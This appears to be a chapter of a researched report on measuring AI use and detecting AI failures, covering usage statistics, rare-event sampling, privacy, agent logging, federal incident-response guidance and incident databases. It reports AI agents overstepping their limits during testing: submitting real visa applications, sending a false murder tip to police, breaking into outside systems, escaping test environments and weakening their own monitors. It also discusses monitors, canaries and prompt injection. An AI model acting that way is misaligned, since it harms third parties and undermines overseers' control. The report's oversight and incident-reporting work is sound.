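People use OpenAI's ChatGPT differently from Claude. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) applied automated classifiers to about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. Over that period, the share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly four-fifths of use, and programming only about 4%. In Clio's first study of Claude, web and mobile app development alone made up over 10% of conversations. A regulator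 who knew only one company's figures would get a misleading picture of how people use chatbots.

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of a much rarer kind of use. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports that OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users (560,000 people) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% (1.2 million) had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The estimates are based on signs in text and are not diagnoses. They also count people rather than messages, so they cannot be compared directly with the shares from Chatterji and colleagues.

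OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also reported that the company had updated ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 mental-health experts, and that responses falling short of its standards had dropped by 65–80%. The estimates are public, but it is hard to tell from outside whether they prompted the update, as the fifth stage requires.

Anyone can recalculate percentages from the aggregate data that Anthropic releases, but they can't tell from it whether Claude sorted the conversations correctly. Outsiders could test the classifiers of Chatterji and colleagues on public conversations, but not on the original ones. To check the crisis estimates, clinicians would have to read a random sample of the conversations, including ones that the detector had not flagged. OpenAI could arrange this under strict confidentiality, or a regulator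 or court with the power to demand the records could order it.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, but Anthropic may redact information such as customer data. Their task is to assess models, safety practices and risks, but a similar arrangement could also cover usage statistics.

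### What a clean sample can rule out

If a developer checks n randomly chosen conversations for a harm whose true rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of finding none solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bank's 149 test questions come from the same formula with p = 0.02, for which the approximation gives 3/0.02 = 150.

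If a developer finds no cases in a sample of one million conversations, the 95% upper bound is therefore three cases per million, or about 3,600 cases if the service handled 1.2 billion conversations in the same period. This assumes that the developer recognises every case it samples. If it recognises only half, the bound doubles to about 7,200. The bound also applies only to the conversations from which the developer drew the sample. The outside researchers' studies at Anthropic, for example, excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, so a finding of no cases would not apply to those customers.

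A system like Clio is even less sensitive to rare events because it drops small groups. If the minimum were 50 conversations, a harm would have to appear in about one of every 20,000 conversations to form its own group in a sample of a million. At that rate, there would be about 60,000 cases in 1.2 billion conversations. Even then, the algorithm might scatter the cases among other groups. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

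One remedy is to filter the conversations first. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations related to American politics and ran Clio only on those. Filtering makes relevant cases a larger share of the sample, but the analysis leaves out any that the filter misses.

### Why many alarms about rare events are false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when the event it looks for is rare. Suppose 0.15% of 800 million weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, and a detector catches 95% of them. The table shows what happens if it also wrongly flags 0.1% or 1% of everyone else.

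| | 0.1% wrongly flagged | 1% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Users who show the signs | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Correctly flagged | 1.14 million | 1.14 million |
| Wrongly flagged | 0.80 million | 7.99 million |
| All flagged | 1.94 million | 9.13 million |
| Share of flags that are correct | 59% | 12% |

Both detectors catch the same people, but only about one in eight of the second detector's flags is correct, because users without the signs outnumber those with them by more than 600 to one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the company responds to a flag. A false alarm does little harm if the chatbot only shows a helpline number, but it could do serious damage if the company calls the police.

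A developer that knows its detector's error rates can correct its statistics for false alarms. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of users flagged, then divides the result by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the first column, the detector flags about 0.242% of users, so the corrected estimate is (0.242% − 0.1%) / (95% − 0.1%) ≈ 0.15%, which matches the true share.

But the correction is very sensitive to small mistakes. If the developer believes that its false-alarm rate is 0.1% when it is really 0.15%, it will estimate that 0.20% of users show the signs. That extra false alarm per 2,000 people adds about 400,000 people to the estimate. Measuring the false-alarm rate precisely enough is also difficult. If the true rate is 0.1%, experts who review 10,000 ordinary cases would find ten false alarms on average, but could easily find four or sixteen by chance. To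 measure the rate more precisely, they would have to read far more conversations, and privacy rules exist to limit such reading.

### Trading detail for privacy

Minimum group sizes do not prevent every disclosure. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low and 29% show medium frustration. If Clio hides the "high" category because it is too small, a reader can still work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic does not regard this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or organisation. Larger minimums make such disclosures less likely but also hide small communities and unusual uses.

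Differential privacy mathematically guarantees a limit on how much any one person's data can affect what is published. An analysis satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

The simplest way to make a count differentially private is to add random noise, so that including or removing one person's data changes the probability of any published result by at most a fixed factor. If each person counts at most once and the noise follows a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, then at ε = 0.1 this factor is e^0.1 ≈ 1.11, and 95% of published counts fall within (1/0.1) × ln 20 ≈ 30 of the true number. An error of 30 hardly matters for a group of 10,000 people, but it is 60% of a group of 50. Publishing more counts about the same people weakens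 the guarantee. Ten such counts bring the total ε to 1 and the factor to about 2.7.

Noise is easy to add to a number but harder to add to a written description. Tamkin and colleagues therefore considered formal privacy guarantees difficult and relied on layers of practical safeguards. To provide a formal guarantee, *Urania* (2025) proposes having a model extract keywords from users' requests, then using differentially private methods to group the requests, select keywords and count them. The guarantee holds even if the model fails to follow an instruction to leave out private details. Urania is a research proposal, so it belongs at the first stage of adoption.

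Stronger privacy protections make safety work harder, because the rare patterns they hide may include the misuse that a developer most needs to find. Anthropic handles this conflict by applying the privacy safeguards to research, while giving safety investigations detailed data with strict limits on who may see it. Users still have to trust the company to enforce those limits.

### Measuring use without the developers' logs

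Outsiders can also study AI use through public data. Agents need tools to read files, send emails or make payments, and programmers publish many of these tools in open repositories. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, examined about 177,000 of these tools in *How Are AI Agents Used?* (2026). Software development accounted for 67% of the tools. Tools that change something outside the model, such as file editors, rose from 27% to 65% of use over 16 months, measured by downloads.

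The institute needed no company's permission for this, and it produced public data covering the work of many developers. However, a download does not show that an agent used the tool, and companies' private tools do not appear in open repositories. Finding out what agents did requires records of their actions.

Statistics offices measure AI use by surveying businesses. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 20% of EU businesses with at least ten workers used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks and found that use rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024. The data from these surveys are public and, unlike a developer's logs, cover firms that use a competitor's model or no AI, so they are better evidence of how widely AI has spread.

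Business surveys are weak evidence of what people do with AI. A firm that tried a chatbot once can count the same as one that uses AI to make thousands of decisions a day. Managers may also miss AI use through employees' personal accounts. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. The Census Bureau first asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, so a firm that used it only for bookkeeping could reasonably answer "no".

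For more detail, researchers need access to conversations or to analyses of them. Public collections of conversations are a limited substitute. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on two of them and found many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat, and more attempts to test the models' limits in LMSYS-Chat-1M than in Claude's ordinary traffic. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024) argues for giving researchers access to usage data.

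Anthropic's pilot is a working example of access by agreement. Anthropic found it slow and expensive to run, partly because employees reviewed every group description before sharing it, and has not decided how far it can expand the programme. It also chose three teams it already had relationships with, which was sensible for a first trial, but a company that picks its own researchers can avoid those most likely to embarrass it. A legal right of access could take that choice away from developers, but proposals for one are still at the first stage.

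## Recording what AI agents do and detecting unintended actions

A transcript of a chatbot conversation is a nearly full record of what the chatbot did, because it only wrote text. An agent also sends payments, edits files and submits forms, often in systems that belong to other people. To find out what it did, an investigator has to combine records from several places, which is possible only if someone kept them.

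Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and the agent orders a payment of £4,000 to one of them. The bank makes the payment, but the connection drops before its confirmation arrives. The agent assumes the payment failed and orders it again, so the supplier receives £8,000. The table shows what the wholesaler would need to reconstruct the mistake.

| Record | In the example | What it helps to establish |
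|---|---|---|
| Instructions, and everything the agent read during the task | "Pay all invoices due this week", and the invoice itself | Whether anyone told the agent to pay twice |
| Tool calls, with times and exact inputs | Two orders for £4,000, a minute apart | What the agent tried to do |
| Credentials | The accounts clerk's bank login | Whose authority the agent used, and what else it could have reached |
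| Network traffic | Two connections to the bank, one of which broke off | Which outside systems the agent contacted |
| Results | An error message, then a confirmation | What information the agent had when it chose its next step |

Running the agent again would be a poor substitute for these records, because the error might not recur. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop made this point, according to ExecutiveGov.

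US federal guidance from October 2026 calls for similar evidence. According to National Law Review, organisations should keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that are detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's steps, tool calls and reasoning traces, which are the notes a model writes as it works through a task. They should also record actions that a control rejected. If the bank had refused ten unusual payments on Thursday, a record of those refusals would have given the wholesaler warning of what happened on Friday. Logs this detailed contain personal data, and National Law Review advises companies to reconcile them with their privacy and deletion rules before an incident.

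### The agent's log and the other system's log

The wholesaler's log shows one failed payment and one successful payment, while the bank's log shows two successful payments. Nobody has tampered with either log. An investigator would need the bank's log to see where the money went and the wholesaler's to see why the agent ordered the second payment. With only one of them, the investigator would misunderstand what happened or miss part of it.

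The co-founder of Mitiga who criticised the federal guidance in TechRadar recommends checking an agent's account of its actions against the log of the system it acted on, rather than accepting the account as evidence. When a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor has the record of the agent's steps, while the customer has the logs of its own cloud services, databases and login system. The wholesaler might therefore need a contract term that gives it access to the vendor's record of how the agent handled its payments.

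An agent that can edit files can also edit a log, perhaps just to clear disk space. The usual remedy is to send each log entry immediately to a separate machine, where the agent's credentials don't work. TechRadar notes that agents have also weakened their own monitors.

The operator can also make later changes to the log detectable by chaining its entries. A hash function turns any text into a short string that works as a fingerprint, because even a small change to the text produces a different string. For entry n, the logging software computes h(n) = H(entry n, h(n−1)), where H is the hash function, so each fingerprint depends on the one before. If someone alters entry 40, fingerprint 40 changes, and so does every later one. An auditor who stored the original fingerprint 100 elsewhere would notice the mismatch. However, an auditor can't use the chain to detect an action that was never logged,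 which is another reason to consult the bank's log.

### Identifying an agent to outsiders

The bank's log has a weakness of its own. It shows the clerk's login, so the bank can't distinguish the agent's orders from the clerk's. An agent identifier would solve this. It is a label that accompanies an agent's actions in other people's systems, and Stein and colleagues recommended in 2024 that governments support the idea. A useful identifier would contain:

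- a number for this particular run, since thousands of copies of an agent may be working at once
- the operator's name, and an address for reporting problems
- the model and its version
- what the operator has authorised the agent to do, and until when
- a digital signature, with which the recipient can check that the operator really issued the label.

A website that received a strange form could check the signature and send the run number to the operator. The operator would look up the run in its logs and find the instructions and tool calls that produced the form. The website wouldn't have to learn which customer had started the run, because only the operator could match the number to a person.

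No standard for such identifiers is in general use. Few agents carry labels, so websites have little reason to check for them, which in turn gives operators little reason to add them. The first operators to label their agents may even be at a disadvantage, since many sites block automated visitors and a labelled agent is easier to block. Agents also often work through a person's own browser and accounts, where their clicks look like that person's. An operator with bad intentions would leave the label off, but labels could still be useful for other operators. Those in the 2026 cases described below were well-known companies that had no wish to hide their agents from the websites.

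NIST is still at the planning stage. MeriTalk reports that the agency may develop common concepts and practices for tracing what AI systems do. At the May workshop, participants asked for common formats for incident records and tighter control of "non-human identities" (the accounts and credentials that software uses). Saul (2026), who manages the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers respond to security incidents, advised organisations to list such identities in advance, including keys, service accounts and tokens that let one program act on another's behalf.

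Organisations can do some of this without waiting for a standard. The wholesaler could give its agent a separate bank login with a low payment limit, and could cancel that login without locking out the clerk. The bank would then at least know which orders came from the agent. A separate login doesn't help a public website that accepts forms from anyone, though.

### The ten Key Practices of October 2026

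NIST, NSA and CISA published the federal guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, on 16 October 2026. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. Its ten voluntary practices fall into five stages.

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Make the organisation and its staff ready to respond. | Limit agents to the access their task requires; hold drills; open a channel for reports from outsiders |
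| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors. | Watch the model, the software that runs it, the machine and the network |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity. | Preserve the model and its logs; pause similar agents; revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume. | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
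| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. | Send timelines and transcripts to the organisations affected |

The agencies tell operators to expect agents to often find and exploit badly configured systems. One recommended defence is the canary, a decoy placed where no legitimate task would lead. For example, a developer could leave a fake password outside the area where an agent is meant to work, and any attempt to use it would raise an alarm. Canaries produce few false alarms because nobody has a good reason to touch them, but an agent that goes astray somewhere else won't trigger them. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should also have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or is tampered with.

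The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or ensure human oversight. These limits can be explicit or implicit. An event can count even if it affects nobody outside the organisation, and it can happen during development, testing or use. In a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's network causes both, while one that makes an unauthorised bank transfer may cause only a control incident.

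A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might try to reach a live website during a test and be stopped by a firewall.

Companies can interpret "significant" differently. Nobody told the wholesaler's agent to pay twice, and "pay each invoice once" is surely an implicit policy, but one company might regard a duplicate £4,000 payment as a serious breach and another as a bookkeeping error. The agencies list severity scores as future work. Until companies share a scale, their incident counts will be hard to compare.

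#### Why an attacker's instructions don't count

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. In a prompt injection attack, for example, a fraudster might hide a line in an invoice that tells the agent to pay a different account. NIST, NSA and CISA treat the resulting payment as instructed, so it would not be the primary cause of a control incident. They also treat the actions of a deliberately sabotaged model as instructed.

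The agencies barely explain the reason for this distinction, but there is a good one. When a fraudster's hidden line misdirects an agent, the operator needs better defences against fraudsters, which is familiar work for security staff. If an agent goes beyond its task with no attacker involved, the operator has to examine the model, its training and its instructions. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, observes that the two can produce similar headlines but are very different events. A count that mixed them would be of little use for measuring how often agents overstep by themselves.

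If a wholesaler's AI agent pays a supplier's invoice to the wrong account, the cause might be an instruction hidden in the invoice or the agent's own error. The supplier goes unpaid either way, and the wholesaler can't tell which it was until it investigates. Only the text of the invoice would settle the question, so the log has to include everything the agent read, not just what its operator typed.

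#### Gaps for victims and deployed agents

TechRadar's critic considers this exclusion a blind spot, since companies that use agents have to deal with prompt injection however the government classifies it. He also objects that the list of things to monitor covers the model, its surrounding software, the machine and the network, but leaves out accounts, tokens and permissions. Agents act through these, and they leave records that the agent doesn't write. By his count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions in training or testing between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. He estimates that the total is probably more than 80, but this is his own tally and he sells security services.

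The guidance gives little help to organisations whose systems an agent has compromised. It recommends that developers notify these organisations, even if the agent used their systems only to reach another target, and that developers set up a way for outsiders to report problems to them. The agencies don't explain what a victim should do, such as which logs to keep and for how long. The definition of a control incident covers deployed agents, but the agencies say only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers.

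### Visa applications and a false murder tip

On 9 October, a week before the guidance appeared, Anthropic disclosed a group of cases in which Claude, during testing, had acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. In two of them, models obtained for free some public data that normally costs money, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). Two other cases drew most of the attention.

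In the first episode, Claude was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy didn't work, so Claude found the real website and submitted the form there. The State Department reported that it had received 20 visa applications from an Anthropic model. It processed none of them and found no breach of its systems. Hoefer describes the applications as incomplete and treats the two accounts as one event. That is probably correct, but PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not publicly name the agency that received the practice form.

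The dates are also uncertain. PJ Media, an opinion outlet, reports 19 applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026, citing a State Department official. Hoefer gives the same months but no year.

The other episode began with a test in which Claude interacted with randomly selected websites. On 18 July 2026 it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, with a form for sending information to the police. Claude wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, but left the name and contact fields blank. According to Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news report, its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly rule out submitting forms. Anthropic thought Claude had been producing example content for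 the task rather than trying to mislead anyone.

A spam filter caught the tip before any investigator saw it. The event would probably still qualify as a control incident rather than a near miss if the agencies considered it significant, because the false statement had already reached the police website and violated a very clear implicit policy against inventing evidence in a murder case.

### How Anthropic found them

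The search that uncovered most of these cases began after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then started reviewing its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases found in that review, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

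That scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a separate batch, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. A wider search found a fourth break-in, from January 2026. That search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts, based on the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic then extended the search to tests where it had deliberately given Claude internet access. It first looked for break-ins as serious as the earlier ones and found none, then looked for milder cases.

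The record of the murder tip existed from the day Claude sent it, but nobody found it because nobody had searched that kind of test for such behaviour.

The false homicide tip went undetected for 72 days. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that, according to Philadelphia police, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told them on 7 October, nine days later. The police called the delay of about two months unacceptable. The two periods are worth measuring separately because better monitoring could have shortened the first, while calling the police sooner would have shortened the second.

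If PJ Media's year is correct, the lag for most of the visa applications was far longer. Geo News reports that Anthropic made the discoveries it disclosed to the government in late September 2026, which would be about 13 months after the August 2025 applications and four or five months after the May application.

Long delays can also mean that logs are deleted before anyone knows they are needed. TechRadar gives 90 days as a typical period for keeping logs. The police learned of the tip after 81 days, which would have left them nine days to secure their records under such a policy. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia after an agent breached a Medicare portal, and Google took about four months to confirm that its model Gemini had breached three companies. By then, a company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had no logs of the breach to compare with Google's account.

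### What would have found them sooner

The visa test needed access to one practice website. If Anthropic had sent all traffic through a gateway that permitted only that address, the gateway could have blocked the first application and raised an alarm within seconds. A simpler check, comparing the number of forms the practice site received with the number of tests Claude reported as finished, would have revealed within a day or so that nineteen forms were missing.

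Anthropic could also have tested whether the practice site worked before starting. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company tells outside evaluators to confirm that a task can be completed, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline.

The test that produced the murder tip was meant to visit random websites, so a list of permitted addresses would not have stopped the tip. The limit had to apply to the type of action. The software could have let Claude read any page but held back every form until a person or another model had checked it. This check would slow the test down, but a few minutes' delay is better than false evidence in a murder inquiry.

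The police had the tip 72 days before Anthropic knew about it. To them it was ordinary spam, with no name attached and no sign that an AI company had sent it. If the message had carried a signed agent identifier, the spam filter could have automatically returned it to Anthropic on 18 July.

Spot checks are more likely to catch something an AI agent does repeatedly than something it does once. Before the summer, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts. If the sample was a random 5% and the software recognised every problem it saw, it would have had a 5% chance of catching the single murder tip. If the 19 visa applications from August were in separate transcripts, it would have had about a 62% chance (1 − 0.95^19) of catching at least one.

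Reviewing everything costs more and brings back the problem of false alarms. If software wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of 481 million transcripts, people would have about 4,800 to read. They could do that in a few weeks, but not if the rate were one in a thousand.

### What developers monitor, and what outsiders can check

Anthropic's August post gives an unusually specific account of its monitoring before and after the summer. In April 2026, Anthropic already described offline monitoring of its internal coding agents, in which software examines their activity afterward. The most autonomous agents also worked in isolated environments or under automatic checks, and software reviewed changes to the company's infrastructure code before they took effect. Anthropic acknowledged that it had overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those that other companies ran on its behalf.

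Anthropic then built a classifier for its internal cybersecurity tests that checks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks any action it flags before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also added a similar classifier to its riskier training environments and extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

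Real-time blocking matters because agents work quickly. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk. Offline monitoring can limit the damage and prevent a repeat, but it can't retract a form that an agent has already submitted.

Based on Anthropic's description in August, the new classifier might well have missed the murder tip, because Claude had permission to use the internet and did not try to escape. Submitting a form is an ordinary action, and only someone who knows the task and has seen the earlier steps can judge whether it was appropriate. Anthropic addresses part of this problem by asking outside evaluators to give their monitors a statement of what each exercise allows. After finding the tip, Anthropic told Philadelphia police that it had ended the testing process responsible and added another validation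 step for future tests. Reporter.gr adds that the company now has tools to detect and block such behaviour automatically. That would put this monitoring at the fifth stage of adoption, though this again relies on Anthropic's own account.

Outsiders can verify the parts of these accounts that left traces in their own systems. Philadelphia police could confirm the date of the tip and whether the spam filter caught it, and the State Department could confirm the number of applications. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic for Claude's instructions, the date of discovery and the number of transcripts searched.

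Public collections of incidents have the same limitation. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* combines cases from its own tests with 24 from public documents and two that companies shared anonymously. METR believes most of the public cases occurred in real use. Of these 24 cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which describe a model's testing and behaviour, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. These counts can't be used to tell which company's agents misbehave most, because a developer that published nothing would not appear in them.

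In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, which Rep. Casar's office published, members of Congress asked whether anyone at the company or at Irregular, an outside firm involved in the tests, had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. They also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them, and complained that Anthropic had not answered when they first asked in August. If the logs exist, an independent reviewer could use them to work out when someone could first have spotted the break-ins. Anthropic has said it plans to work with METR on such a review.

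## Collecting reports from users, victims and outside researchers

People outside a company often see a failure first, as Philadelphia police did when they received the false murder tip. Their reports help only if they include enough detail to find the fault and reach someone who can fix it.

### Following one report

Suppose a father asks the chatbot on a pharmacy chain's website how much paracetamol syrup to give his daughter. The syrup comes in two strengths, 120 mg and 250 mg per 5 ml. He says he has the stronger one, but the chatbot gives him the volume for the weaker one, which would be about twice the right dose. He notices that the label gives a smaller volume and decides to tell the pharmacy.

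If the father writes "your chatbot nearly poisoned my child", the pharmacy will learn that something went wrong but not what. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) lists what a standard report should contain: the system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags that help staff decide what to fix first. It also recommends stating how often a bad answer appears. If the father repeats his question 20 times and gets three wrong doses, the best estimate of the error rate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%.

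Anyone who notices a flaw in an AI system first has to find out where to report it. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, found that even experienced researchers often don't know where to submit a flaw, partly because developers keep separate inboxes for different kinds of report. Many people instead use social media to post jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. A thumbs-down button is easier to find, but it doesn't record the reason for the complaint. User ratings also helped push ChatGPT towards flattering people in 2025.

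When a report arrives, staff check for duplicates. If 40 parents have complained about the same syrup, one case with a count of 40 is more useful than 40 separate cases. But one of the 40 may have asked about ibuprofen, and a busy employee who merges everything under "wrong dose" will lose the record of that separate fault.

Someone then has to check the claim. As with the bank's chatbot, a few correct answers prove little. If the system gets the question wrong 15% of the time, an employee who tries it five times has a 44% chance of seeing no error and closing the case. If the father gave the time of his conversation, the employee could find out from the log what happened to him.

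How a report is classified determines who deals with it and how quickly. A wrong dose is dangerous but isn't a security flaw, and Longpre and Appel point out that developers who pay outsiders to find flaws often accept only security flaws. The pharmacy may have copied its form from such a scheme. The hospital incident form at the US Department of Veterans Affairs was similarly limited, with no category for AI.

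The pharmacy can correct its own instructions to the chatbot. But if the fault lies in the model, the developer and other pharmacies that use the same model also need to know. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, found that groups receiving reports rarely share them with others who need them. This leaves the job to the reporter. Zhu and colleagues estimate that telling a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms, which a worried father is unlikely to do.

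Finally, the pharmacy should reply to him, so that staff can ask for any missing detail and he can try his question again after the repair. If he hears nothing, he is less likely to report the next fault.

Small losses at each step add up. If each of the six steps (intake, removing duplicates, checking, classifying, forwarding and replying) loses one report in five, only about 26% get through all six.

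### Three public collections

Victims who get no answer from a company sometimes go to a journalist or a lawyer, and public collections of incidents rely heavily on the resulting articles and court claims. For example, an Australian patient, Rebecca Green, found that an AI program taking notes at her medical appointment had falsely recorded that she used psychedelic mushrooms. The national broadcaster covered her story in August 2026, and the AI Incident Database added it in September. Like this one, most of the database's entries describe failures in public use, but some concern companies' internal systems or tests.

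Sean McGregor began work on that database in 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he explains that he wanted AI companies to have the kind of shared record of failures that made aviation safer. People submit public sources, and human editors decide whether the sources describe a new incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a far larger monitor that automatically sorts news articles. The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from McGregor's database and uses language models to classify them by severity, cause and type of risk.

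| | AI Incident Database | OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | MIT AI Incident Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| How entries are found | Public submissions and editors' own searches | Daily scan of a news feed | Taken from the AI Incident Database |
| Who edits them | People | Language models | Language models |
| Size in late 2026 | Incident numbers up to 1697 in September | About 19,000 incidents and hazards in November | No separate collection |
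| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm | Actual harm (incident) or plausible future harm (hazard) | Same as the AI Incident Database |
| Main blind spot | Harm that nobody made public | Harm that the news did not cover | Anything missing from the original reports |

The sizes of the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are not comparable. The former's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* showed an incident numbered 1697 in September, but that is a serial number rather than a count. The OECD's total of 19,000 is about eleven times as high, largely because its monitor has a different scope. The entries that OECD's *AIM* listed in November 2026 include a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years, Norway's limits on new data centres, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components. The software classified each as something that could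 plausibly lead to harm. Those classifications may be right, but the total does not measure how many times AI has hurt someone.

#### How the OECD's software sorts the news

OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor sorts articles into incidents and hazards. A commercial service collects more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The software then classifies each article separately and gives the event the most common label, which can replace the larger model's. For example, if two out of three articles about an injury focus on future risks, the event is labelled a hazard.

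The OECD doesn't independently verify the articles. It gives the monitor's output as around 10 entries a day in one place and 30 in another. The total rose from about 18,935 to about 19,011 within a few days in November, which fits the higher figure better.

Late coverage can also create duplicate incidents. The software adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to misclassify later articles as a separate event. For example, one incident dated 10 November 2026 concerns Australia's plan for an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a government website in June. Anyone using the November date to look for a trend would place the harm five months too late and might count it twice.

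#### How people edit the other database

Human editors can avoid some of these mistakes, but they also face difficult decisions. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The editors could treat the scandal as one incident or give every family its own entry. They also could not date it exactly. Nobody knew when the faulty parts of the algorithm had come into use, and the end date was unclear because many children had gone into foster care.

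A chatbot with millions of users can make the same mistake thousands of times. The editors proposed calling these repeated failures "variants" if they share the cause, type of harm and system of a known incident. This keeps the list readable, but the incident count is then a poor measure of how many people were harmed.

Some harm has no identifiable victim. The database includes a claim that YouTube recommended election-fraud videos disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. Such a pattern could damage public debate even if no viewer could identify a personal injury. Paeth and colleagues include these cases but admit that they are among the hardest to analyse.

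#### Whether language models can judge severity

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of the tracker. Two people with backgrounds in AI research independently classified the same ten incidents, then agreed on a final answer for each. The initiative compared the classifications of eight language models with those answers.

It measured agreement on severity with quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-level gap counts four times as much as a one-level gap. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two people scored only 0.31, which researchers usually call "fair". They reached 0.56 on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight models scored below zero. After the initiative clarified its instructions, Anthropic's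 Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human scores on all five classifications.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The initiative improved the instructions using the same ten incidents on which it then scored the model, though it plans to test new ones. The comparison also favours the models, because it measures how often they agreed with a final answer reached after discussion, but how often two people agreed with each other before any discussion. Those two people often disagreed about severity, so a model can match their level of agreement without rating severity reliably. Any chart of "severe AI incidents" from such a system should therefore have wide error bars.

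#### Causes, and the companies that know them

None of the three collections can reliably establish why a system failed. Marko Grobelnik, Slovenia's digital champion at the European Commission, complained that current monitoring offers no "notion of causality" while discussing the OECD's data at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (Business Standard, 2026). News reports rarely give the model version or the instructions a company had added. Paeth and colleagues note that even the company may lack the necessary logs.

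Companies still know far more about incidents than journalists do. McGregor blames their silence mainly on the fear of lawsuits, since a victim's lawyer would want a detailed record of harm. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about two thousand similar suits were pending. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn these into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability.

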